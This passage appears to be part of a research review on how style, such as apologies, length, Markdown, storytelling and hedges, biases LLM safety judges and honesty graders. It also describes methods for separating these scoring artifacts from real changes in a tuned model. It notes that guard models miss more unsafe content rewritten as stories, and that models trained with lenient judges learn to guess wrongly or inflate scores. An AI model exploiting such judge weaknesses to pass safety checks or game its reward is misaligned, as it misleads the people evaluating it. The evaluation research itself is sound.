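Verbosity had a small and usually negative effect in these safety comparisons. Seven of the eleven judges rated the longer copy as less safe, three rated it slightly safer and one rated the two equally. The added length did not change a model's win rate by more than 2 points with any judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found a preference for length partly because longer answers in those studies also contained more information, whereas their own rephrasing kept the meaning fixed.

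The effect of length may also depend on the criterion. Elaboration can make a recipe or an explanation seem more helpful, but a harmful response seem more harmful. That would explain why judges that reward length in one task penalise it in another, although the experiment did not test this directly. The verbosity results for the two Command R judges are less reliable because Command R did the rephrasing, and judges sometimes favour text from their own model family.

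### Agreement with people does not measure robustness

Researchers usually validate a judge by checking how often it agrees with human labels. In this study, overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. Larger models generally agreed with people more often than smaller ones, but they were not consistently less sensitive to style. Llama 3 70B, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant single out for its strong agreement with people, favoured apologetic copies by 66 points.

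High agreement with people can hide such a weakness when style and safety are correlated in the labelled data. If 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge can match people's labels most of the time based on apologies alone. Its agreement will fall when it scores a tuned model whose refusals have a different style.

Combining judges helped somewhat. The researchers took the majority verdict of a panel of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, chosen partly because the last two favoured opposite positions. This panel was less sensitive than most single judges and agreed with people about as well as the best of them, but apologies and position still affected its verdicts. A panel cancels a bias only if its members are biased in different directions, and nearly all of these judges favoured apologies.

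### Layout and register

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested rewrites that change the form of a whole response, using 100 responses that people had already labelled, 50 as unsafe and 50 as safe. Another language model rewrote each response as a bullet list, in a formal news style and as a story, with instructions to preserve its meaning and information. New human labels matched the originals for all of the bullet lists and stories and 99% of the news versions.

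Four open models trained to detect harmful content then labelled each version. One came from HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and the others were the guard models ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. The table converts the published error rates into numbers of responses. Each cell gives the number of unsafe responses the model missed, followed by the number of safe responses it wrongly flagged, each out of 50.

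| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

Storytelling raised the HarmBench model's false-negative rate, the share of unsafe responses it missed, from 0.12 to 0.36. This is a rise of only 12 responses, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The model had missed six originals, so at most six verdicts could have changed from wrong to right. Even then, 18 would have changed from right to wrong, and a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if both directions were equally likely. WildGuard's rise of five responses could more easily be due to chance.

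Bullet points changed the number of missed responses by at most one for any judge. Human labels barely changed for any style, which suggests that the judges' new misses were errors. However, a safe-or-unsafe label cannot show whether a story is less useful to someone with bad intentions than the original instructions. Some judges may have responded to a real loss of practical detail too small to change the human label.

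The effect on a model's overall score also depends on the false alarms. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are unsafe both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning changes all its outputs from ordinary prose to stories. With the error rates in the table, the HarmBench model would flag 28.6% of the outputs before and 19.0% after, while Llama Guard 3 would flag 20.4% before and 26.0% after. The model's score would improve on one evaluator and worsen on the other, with no change in safety. The Llama Guard rise depends on a difference of only three false alarms, so it may not be real, but the example shows how the same change of style can move two evaluators' scores in opposite directions.

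Layout matters much more when judges compare the quality of answers. Soumik also gave the five judges answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a notation that produces headings, bold text and bullet lists. Averaged over both orders, the net preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. For four of the five judges, this preference was larger than the effect of padding or close to it.

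Headings and lists can make an answer easier to read, so the judges' preference for Markdown may be partly justified. To check, Soumik and a volunteer chose between the two versions of 30 answers, and they preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same answers, four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. There were only two annotators, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, but the gap is wide. The judges' preference also varied with the subject. Claude chose Markdown for every mathematics and factual question but had no net preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred prose.

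### Telling a style effect from noise

A judge may give different verdicts on the same input even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, is set to zero. Evaluators usually use this setting and assume it makes verdicts repeatable. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant ran their judges twice at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts. They attribute this partly to the way servers group incoming requests, which slightly alters the calculations and can change a close decision.

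In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) designed a restyling test that accounts for such noise. They collected 600 published replies to harmful requests, half harmful and half refusals, and added fixed text before or after each reply without changing the reply itself. Eight judges scored each reply with and without the additions, so every comparison is between two versions of the same reply.

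The flip rate is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that change when the text is added, so each flip is a new error. The noise floor is the share of unaltered replies for which three identical runs do not all give the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues treat a flip rate as a real effect only if its confidence interval lies above the judge's noise floor.

This standard is cautious because a noise floor from three runs is 1.5 times the disagreement that chance would cause between one plain and one altered version. If a judge gives its less common verdict on a reply with probability q, two runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and three runs do not all agree with probability 3q(1 − q). Zhou's noise floors are therefore not directly comparable with the 5.7% that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant measured from two runs.

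Additions that changed only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, compared with noise floors of about 0.5% and 0.3%. For every other language-model judge, the tone-only flip rate was at most 0.6%. Additions that also introduced a new claim had larger effects on some judges, but it is debatable whether these count as changes of style.

Even the tone-only results for the two sensitive judges are tentative. A flipped verdict can be an error in either direction, so Zhou and colleagues also counted the changes in each direction. For one addition, 14 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts changed from unsafe to safe and 5 changed from safe to unsafe. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. None of the tone-only increases in error remained significant after a correction for testing several additions.

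Counting verdict changes by direction also reveals shifts that a flip rate misses. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one tone-only addition had a flip rate of zero but changed the verdict on ten harmful replies from safe to unsafe. The flip rate excluded these changes because they corrected wrong verdicts. They still raised the share of replies flagged, which an evaluator comparing two models would record as a difference between them.

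DeepSeek's judge had a noise floor of 4.8%, higher than its flip rate for any addition, so the experiment cannot show whether style affects its verdicts. Newer judges are not necessarily more stable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that verdicts on identical input at temperature zero changed 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku, 5.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 6.8% for GPT-5.4-mini.

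When models are compared over many outputs, random changes in the judge's verdicts mostly cancel out. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts, but this moved model win rates by only 0.5 points. A bias towards apologies shifts verdicts in the same direction every time, so adding more outputs does not remove it.

### Changing the judge's instructions

Two of the eight judges in Zhou's experiment were the same model, GPT-4o-mini, with different instructions. Both sets of instructions told it to grade content, not tone. The shorter set told it to disregard tone, disclaimers and framing and to decide only whether the reply contained specific, usable harmful content. The tone-only flip rate was 2.1% with the longer set and no more than 0.6% with the shorter one. The model and the replies were the same, so the instructions must account for the difference, but the two sets differed in more than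 their treatment of tone.

The shorter instructions may make the judge slightly more likely to call harmless replies unsafe. When the researchers added a stern warning to refusals, the judge wrongly changed 2.3% of its verdicts to unsafe under the shorter instructions, compared with 0.4% under the longer ones. The difference comes from a handful of replies and could be chance, but it is still a reason to test new instructions on harmless outputs as well as harmful ones.

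Human annotators checked a sample of 100 flips and confirmed that the judge's new verdict was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the original dataset had labelled a reply as a refusal although it contained usable harmful content. This is good support for the method, but about half of the sampled flips came from a simple keyword filter that the researchers had included for comparison. One of the two annotators was an author, and the independent annotator labelled only 40 items.

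The judges in this experiment were small or mid-sized models, and the replies came from models that are now several generations old, so the flip rates may be out of date. An evaluator can still use the same design with any judge and any set of outputs.

### One judge on several tasks

Several of these studies tested GPT-4o, though not always the same version. With Soumik's plain prompt, it showed almost no preference between short and padded answers, but with the most elaborate prompt it favoured the padded ones by 28 points. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked it which of two near-identical texts was safer, it favoured the shorter one by 14 points. It had the weakest preference for Markdown of Soumik's five judges but the second-strongest preference for apologies among the eleven safety judges.

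Evaluators therefore can't correct for GPT-4o's response to style by subtracting a single standard number. They have to measure the effect on the same kind of outputs, with the same judge instructions, as in the comparison. Another reason to test honesty separately is that a hedge can be part of what the judge should grade.

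## How do judges score hedged answers for truth and honesty?

Judges often mark a correct answer as wrong because it contains a hedge. In the most detailed experiment, the penalty ranged from about 3 percentage points for one judge to 47 for another. Whether this penalty is an error depends on the purpose of the honesty test. The test may be meant to measure whether an answer is correct, whether it avoids asserting anything false, or whether it expresses only as much confidence as the model has grounds for.

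### Correctness, truthfulness and fitting confidence

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of correctness with 4,326 short factual questions. A judge compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer is marked incorrect however tentative it is, but a tentative answer can still be marked correct if it is right. The judge's instructions, reproduced in *SealQA* (2025), include an example of a correct answer that warns it needs double-checking.

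*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truthfulness with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It counts an answer as truthful if the answer asserts nothing false, so declining to answer is truthful. Human graders give each answer one of 13 labels, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1, and answers that score at least 0.5 count as truthful.

An answer's confidence is fitting when its wording matches the model's own uncertainty, but there is no standard scale for measuring that match. The table applies all three criteria to possible answers about a bridge that opened in 1931.

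| Answer | Correctness (SimpleQA) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | Confidence is fitting if the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1931" | Correct | 1.0 | is sure |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 1931" | Correct | 0.8 | is unsure |
| "1925" | Incorrect | 0.0 | is sure, though mistaken |
| "I'm not sure, but I think 1925" | Incorrect | 0.2 | is unsure |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | 1.0 | has no good guess |

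Hedging never moves an answer across TruthfulQA's 0.5 threshold, but it does change the average score. If a share t of a model's plain answers are true and the rest are false, its average is t. Adding a hedge to every answer changes the average to

0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.6t

A model that is right 20% of the time gains 12 points from hedging every answer, while one that is right 90% of the time loses 16. The scoring scale causes this, so it would happen even with a perfect judge.

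Refusals have a larger effect. A model that answered "No comment" to every question would count as perfectly truthful, so Lin and colleagues also score how informative each answer is. With an ordinary prompt, the largest GPT-3 model was truthful on 20.4% of questions, and both truthful and informative on 18.2%. A prompt that told it to decline unless completely certain raised truthfulness to 58.1%, but raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21.4%. Fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline could have the same effect.

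### TruthfulQA's trained judge

Human grading is slow, so Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller GPT-3 model, GPT-judge, to label answers to the benchmark's questions as true or false. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that humans had labeled. To test the method on unfamiliar models, they trained versions without one model family's answers and tested each version on the family left out. For the largest model in each family, these versions matched human labels 90% to 96% of the time.

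GPT-judge did worse when the style of the answers changed. Agreement fell to 79.8% when a prompt made GPT-3 answer in the style of a blog post. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-judge tended to misclassify qualified answers and struggled with answers of several sentences. For example, it labelled as false a true answer that said the danger of swallowing powdered glass depends on the size of the particles.

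The judge's agreement on answers written by a person was 89.5%, lower than the 94% it would have reached by labelling every answer true. Since only 6% of the answers were false, the judge must have labelled true answers as false in at least 4.5% of cases. A tuned model that started to write careful, qualified answers could lose points in the same way.

### When a hedge counts as a refusal

Some evaluations count a hedged answer as an abstention. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses the SimpleQA instructions for its main judge. Its second scorer is a rule that records an abstention if the first sentence contains a phrase such as "not sure" or "unknown". If the right answer is 1931, "I'm not sure, but I think 1931" is correct under the SimpleQA instructions but an abstention under the rule.

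Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right, and fine-tuning adds "I'm not sure, but" to a random 30% of all its answers without otherwise changing them. A judge that counts hedged answers as abstentions would then score 42% of the answers as correct, 28% as wrong and 30% as abstentions.

Language-model judges can also count a hedged answer as an abstention. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) gives its judge "I am not sure" as an example of abstention. In *Cortex* (2026), the "not attempted" label covers expressions of uncertainty and vague answers as well as refusals. The "hedging rate" in the published table of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) is the share of questions not attempted, rather than the share of answers that contain a hedge.

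In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for answers that the SimpleQA judge grades inconsistently. They had it grade each answer ten times with high randomness, then read the answers whose grades varied most. These included hedges, soft refusals and claims that the information does not exist. The paper's revised instructions for the judge count an answer that lists several candidates as not attempted unless it commits to one. Without that rule, a model could gain points by listing guesses.

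A refusal can also contain a false statement. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that the judge too readily chose "not attempted" when a model invented a reason for not knowing, such as a lack of clear records. The revised instructions tell the judge to mark such answers incorrect.

How a benchmark counts refusals can determine which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o had higher overall accuracy, but Claude was right more often when it answered (44.5% against 38.0%). Wei and colleagues suggest giving one point for a correct answer, none for a refusal and a penalty of p points for a wrong answer. On these results, Claude scores higher whenever p is above about 0.38.

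### EMBER: the same answer with and without a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests whether judges can ignore hedges when they are asked only about correctness. Its benchmark, EMBER, contains 2,000 answers to trivia and search-engine questions, half from GPT-4 and half from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with human labels for correctness. The researchers used GPT-4o to write two more versions of each answer, one with a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident" and one with a phrase of doubt such as "I'm not sure". They took the phrases from the 20 most common of each kind in language models' output and checked that the facts in the answers had not changed.

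Five judges received the question, the reference answer and one version of the answer, and replied yes or no. The table shows how often they were right about GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were correct and 156 were wrong.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, certain | Correct, hedged | Wrong, plain | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
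| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

The GPT-4 Turbo row combines the paper's separate results for each question set, because the paper's main table appears to swap that judge's figures for correct and wrong answers. The combined results show a small penalty for hedges, although the paper's text describes GPT-4 Turbo as favouring them.

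A hedge makes a judge more likely to reject an answer, whether or not the answer is right. This lowers the judge's sensitivity to correct answers and raises its specificity, so the better results on wrong answers don't mean that hedges help the judge.

The penalty for hedging also depends on the source of the answer. On the Bing chatbot's correct answers, hedges cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy as a judge by 25.8 points instead of 47.2, and GPT-4o's by 6.6 instead of 19.0.

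About a quarter of the added phrases were "I cannot say for certain", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "I don't know", which sound like the start of a refusal. A judge might take "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but it was Rick" as a refusal to commit. Such sentences don't seem to have misled people. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged the same 100 answers, and their accuracy was 87.3% on the plain and certain versions and 87.0% on the hedged one. This sample is large enough to rule out a penalty in people as large as Llama-3-8B's, but too small to rule out one of 3 points.

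### Hedges in paired comparisons

The second part of EMBER has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders and chose between them without a reference answer. When neither answer had an added phrase, Llama-3-8B chose the correct one 77.0% of the time. When only the correct answer had a hedge, that fell to 46.8%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much less, from 93.3% to 88.3%.

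The judges generally preferred plain wording to phrases of certainty, and phrases of certainty to hedges. All five chose a hedged correct answer less often when the wrong answer was worded plainly than when it used phrases of certainty.

The researchers also compared whole models, with Llama-3-70B as the judge. It preferred GPT-4o's answers to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. Llama-3-70B was one of the steadiest judges when it had a reference answer. Without one, a judge may treat a hedge as evidence that the answer is wrong, which is sometimes reasonable.

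Changing the judge's instructions gave mixed results. Asking Llama-3-70B to reason step by step reduced the penalty for hedging from 16.5 points to 7.7 in paired comparisons, but raised it from 3.0 to 13.6 on GPT-4's correct answers to single questions. With a warning that such phrases may be deceiving, the penalty on those answers was 4.3 points.

### What added hedges do to a tuned model's score

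EMBER's figures can show how much a change of style alone might move a score. Suppose a reference model answers 84.4% of questions correctly, as GPT-4 did here, and never hedges. Llama-3-8B would accept 95.0% of its correct answers and, by mistake, 53.2% of its wrong ones:

no hedges: 0.844 × 0.950 + 0.156 × 0.532 = 88.5%

all answers hedged: 0.844 × 0.478 + 0.156 × 0.128 = 42.3%

If fine-tuning adds hedges to a random 30% of answers and changes no facts, the measured score is a mixture of the two:

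0.7 × 88.5% + 0.3 × 42.3% = 74.6%

The tuned model appears to have lost 14 points of accuracy. The score would fall from 81.0% to 75.9% with GPT-4o as the judge, and only from 85.0% to 83.9% with Llama-3-70B.

A model that hedged in the right places would hardly score better. If it hedged 30% of its answers, including all the wrong ones, its hedges would be a useful warning to readers, but the Llama-3-8B judge would still score it at just 75.4%. Hedging lowers a correct answer's chance of acceptance by 47 points and a wrong answer's by 40, so this judge barely rewards a model for hedging wrong answers rather than correct ones.

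### When terse training removes hedges

By the same arithmetic, removing hedges raises measured accuracy. If the reference model hedges 30% of its answers and fine-tuning on terse examples removes every hedge, Llama-3-8B's measured accuracy would rise from 74.6% to 88.5%, and GPT-4o's from 75.9% to 81.0%. The gain would not come from added knowledge, and if the hedges reflected real uncertainty, removing them would also make the model less honest. These figures are projections from EMBER, not measurements of a model tuned on terse answers.

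Terse training might also make a model guess where it would have said "I don't know", which is a real change in behaviour. If the reference model declines 30% of questions, and the tuned model guesses at them and is right a fifth of the time, accuracy rises by 6 points and the share of wrong answers rises by 24 points. *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes that guessing is the best strategy when a benchmark scores only accuracy. If wrong answers instead carry a penalty p, as Wei and colleagues suggest, a guess raises the expected score only when its chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9.

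Training a model with a lenient judge can make it decline fewer questions and give more wrong answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) rewarded one model according to an answer key and another according to a Qwen judge without the key. Both methods gave the same credit for "I don't know". The model trained with the key declined 38% of questions and got 16% wrong, while the one trained with the judge declined 17% and got 33% wrong, because the judge kept rewarding wrong answers. A model trained with a much stricter judge declined 63% and got only 4% wrong, but it also answered only 33% correctly, compared with 50% for the model trained with the lenient judge.

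### Has the penalty shrunk in newer judges?

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of confident tone in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. They took 351 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen a favorite, then had a language model make the rejected answer more assertive and the preferred one less so. The table gives each judge's flip rate.

| Judge | Flip rate |
|---|---|
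| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% |
| Four judges fine-tuned for grading | 26.3% to 68.4% |
| Seven reward models | 6.3% to 28.1% |

The stronger judges from 2025 were clearly less sensitive to tone than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their remaining changes of verdict may be partly noise. Across all twelve biases in the study, 384 of Claude's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, compared with 1,087 and 118 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, the researchers had used Gemini 2.5 Pro to discard pairs in which it no longer picked the better answer. This removes pairs whose meaning changed, but it can also remove those in which a confident tone is most misleading.

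It is less clear that judges have improved since GPT-4o. In EMBER's closest equivalent test, which pairs a hedged correct answer with a confident wrong one, about 4% of GPT-4o's correct verdicts flipped to wrong. That is lower than any rate in the table, but the two tests use different answers, so their rates are not directly comparable. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only judge in both, had a flip rate of about 21% on EMBER and 35.3% on the newer test. The newer test also includes no flagship model from late 2026.

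Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, found that confident phrasing and extra length shifted judges' choices even when the summaries were otherwise identical. They warn that judges that reason through set criteria can still fit their reasons to irrelevant cues. Such cues had much less influence when the judges had to write down evidence from the source before scoring and could not then revise it.

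In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models gave confident job-interview answers an average score of 3.276 and hedged ones 2.610. Every model tested scored the confident answers higher. But some employers may want confidence, so this gap is less clearly an error than EMBER's.

### When a judge should penalise a hedge

EMBER treats every hedge as irrelevant, which is right for a test of correctness. But a judge of honesty may have good reason to lower the grade for hedging, because a model that adds "I'm not sure" to everything gives readers no way to tell its guesses from its solid answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people also hedge to be polite or to protect their credibility, so a model that imitates human writing may produce hedges that have little to do with uncertainty.

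Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such empty hedges in 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. If 5 of 20 contradict it, the confidence is 0.75. They then averaged the confidence of the sentences containing each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely".

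Different phrases usually had similar average confidence, and the average for a given phrase changed from one dataset to another. When averages from one dataset were used to predict GPT-5's confidence behind new sentences, the error was 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on others. Much of the apparent stability in the phrases' ranking came from counting "no hedge" as a phrase. Without it, the average correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for one Qwen model. A judge may therefore learn something about the model's confidence from the presence of a hedge, but little from the choice of phrase.

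A judge cannot tell from the text alone whether a hedge is warranted. Suppose two models both write "I'm not sure, but I think 1931". When asked 20 more times, one answers 1931 every time and the other only 8 times. The hedge is unnecessary for the first model and fitting for the second, but to distinguish them a judge would need the repeated answers or some other estimate of each model's confidence. Even this evidence would not show whether the confidence is justified, because a model can repeat a common misconception every time.

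If the model is answering from a document, the judge also needs that document. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a court must excuse a juror who knows the accused. The retrieved passage says only that the court may do so. One candidate answer explains this, and the other says the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer. The researchers prefer the explanation because the passage supports a limited answer. When they remove the relevant passages, they prefer the refusal, even to a fluent answer.

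## Which tests separate a scorer artifact from a real change?

Length, dialect, apologies and hedges can change a score even when the property it measures stays the same. An evaluator who finds a gap between a tuned model and its reference model therefore needs to know how much of the gap comes from style. Rewriting the outputs, comparing outputs of equal length and adding a second scorer each give part of the answer.

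### How content and style reach the score

Fine-tuning changes both content and style, and both affect the score. Content also partly determines style. For example, a model that stops refusing harmful requests will also stop apologising, and its answers will get longer because instructions take more words than a refusal.

If a fine-tuned model gives harmful instructions and no longer apologizes, a judge may lower its safety grade partly because of the instructions and partly because of the missing apologies. Only the effect of the instructions reflects a real change. Holding style fixed removes the effect of the missing apologies and leaves the effect of the content.

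Length is harder to hold fixed than style, because extra sentences usually add content. The score gap that remains at equal style can also include scorer errors, since a scorer may mis-score harmless content, such as the name of a social group. The table shows the limits of each test.

| Test | What it can isolate | What it cannot isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Restyling | The effect of writing style on the score, if rewriting preserves the content | Scoring errors that the content itself causes |
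| Equal length, by matching or regression | The gap between the models at the same length | The effects of other style features, or whether the extra text is harmful |
| Second scorer | Errors peculiar to the original scorer | Errors that both scorers make |

### Rewriting one model's outputs in the other's style

A language model can rewrite the tuned model's outputs in the reference model's style, and the original scorer can then grade the new versions. If S(T, R) is the average score of the tuned model's content in the reference model's style, the measured gap splits into two parts:

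S(T, T) − S(R, R) = [S(T, T) − S(T, R)] + [S(T, R) − S(R, R)]

The first bracket is the effect of style, and the second is the difference in content. Rewriting the reference model's outputs in the tuned model's style gives S(R, T), which provides a second estimate of each. The two estimates can differ because slang, for example, might add a lot to the score of a harmless answer but almost nothing to that of an answer already full of insults. With a language-model judge, the style effect also has to exceed the judge's noise floor.

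The main risk is that the rewriter changes the content. Suppose a tuned model writes "those people are parasites" and the rewriter turns it into "that group relies heavily on public support". The score falls because the abuse is gone, but the evaluator may conclude that the original score was an artifact of informal style. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) deliberately used language models to make this kind of change, removing toxic language from political tweets while keeping the underlying message.

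### Rewriting twice

Rewriters also make small, unrequested changes. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. They therefore rewrite each text into the other style and then back again, and compare the two rewritten versions with each other, not with the original. Both versions have corrected typos, so the corrections cancel.

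In one example, a film review begins with a vowel and is full of typos. A reward model scored it −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a consonant, also fixing the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the typos had caused the whole difference. The first rewrite alone would have suggested that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points.

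For a tuned model's output y, the estimated effect of its style is

score of y rewritten twice (to the reference style and back) − score of y rewritten once (to the reference style)

Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite method where they expected the true effect to be about zero. In one test, they added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. As they added more typos, the estimated penalty for an opening vowel grew under both the single-rewrite method and a plain comparison of the reviews, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. In another test, they scored film reviews with a sentiment classifier and made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The plain comparison showed a false effect of length because of this correlation, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

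These tests show that the method avoids false alarms, but not that it measures a large style effect accurately. On several leading reward models, the method also gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than plain comparisons did. Some of the length bias reported in reward models may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

The rewriter's errors cancel if it makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and each change moves the score by the same amount, whatever the style or content. Toxic text may violate both assumptions. A rewriter may soften insults when it makes slang formal but not when it makes formal prose slangy. Once the first rewrite has removed an insult, the second can't restore it, and the test then measures the effect of style on text that is no longer abusive. Thresholds also break the second assumption, so the test works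 better with continuous scores than with yes-or-no labels.

Comparing the twice-rewritten outputs with the originals is a useful check. The two should have the same style and content, so a large difference in score means the rewriter changed something else that affects the score. Reber and colleagues also recommend reading the rewrites, since there is no ground truth for their quality. Cost is rarely an obstacle, as they rewrote 25,000 film reviews twice for about $60.

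### Comparing outputs of equal length

Length is easy to measure, so an evaluator can adjust for it without rewriting anything. The best-known method is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues. They fit a regression to the judge's choices between a model m and a baseline b:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic[θ(m) − θ(b) + φ × tanh(length difference / SD) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The θ terms are each model's overall strength. The length difference is the length of m's answer minus that of b's, SD is the standard deviation of that difference across questions, and φ is how strongly the judge reacts to the length difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less as the difference grows. γ(x) is the difficulty of question x, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models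 differently.

To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average over the questions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic[θ(m) − θ(b) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) × γ(x)]

Setting the length term to zero predicts how often the judge would prefer m if m's answers were as long as the baseline's, without shortening any answers or rerunning the judge. As an invented example, suppose the θ terms differ by 0.1, φ is 0.8, the question term is zero and the tuned model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The predicted win rate is 67% with the length term and 52.5% without it, so most of the tuned model's apparent lead on that question comes from length.

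The correction made the leaderboard much harder to influence through length. Prompting GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers had moved its raw win rate by about 41 points, but moved its corrected rate by only about 10, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression can still attribute the effect of poor content to length. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the basic length-controlled estimate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to short length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the estimate to 12.2%, which was still too high. A fine-tuned model whose bad answers are short, such as single letters,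 could get an inflated score in the same way.

For a toxicity classifier, the simplest equivalent is

score = a + b × (1 if the tuned model wrote the text, 0 otherwise) + c × length

where b is the estimated gap at equal length. The estimate is reliable only if the two models' lengths overlap. If every tuned output is longer than every reference output, the regression has to guess how either model would score at the other's length.

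Matching avoids that guess by comparing only outputs of similar length, but it can pair very different kinds of answers. At 40 words, the reference model's outputs might be mostly refusals, while the tuned model's might be mostly short answers. Comparing outputs to the same prompts doesn't solve this, because fine-tuning may have changed which prompts get short replies.

### When the extra length matters

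Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, object that longer answers often win because they contain more information, in which case correcting for length removes a real advantage. They prompted GPT-4 for different kinds of answer and compared these with the leaderboard's baseline answers. They also used a matched baseline of GPT-4 answers from the same 200-word length band as the answer being tested. The table shows how often people and a GPT-4 judge preferred the prompted answers.

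| Prompted answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

With the usual baseline, the length-controlled rates are further from people's choices than the raw rates are, as Hu and colleagues point out. But the length-controlled rate is meant to predict choices between answers of equal length, and the matched baseline is a closer test of that. With the matched baseline, the length-controlled rate is closer to people's choices than the raw rate in all three rows, though it is still 9.5 points too low for the detailed, relevant and logical answers.

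Adjusting for length could also hide much of a real increase in toxicity, for example if a tuned model adds an abusive paragraph to each answer. An evaluator therefore needs both the raw gap in scores and the gap at equal length, just as they need the toxic share both per answer and per sentence. They also have to read some of the extra text to see whether it is padding.

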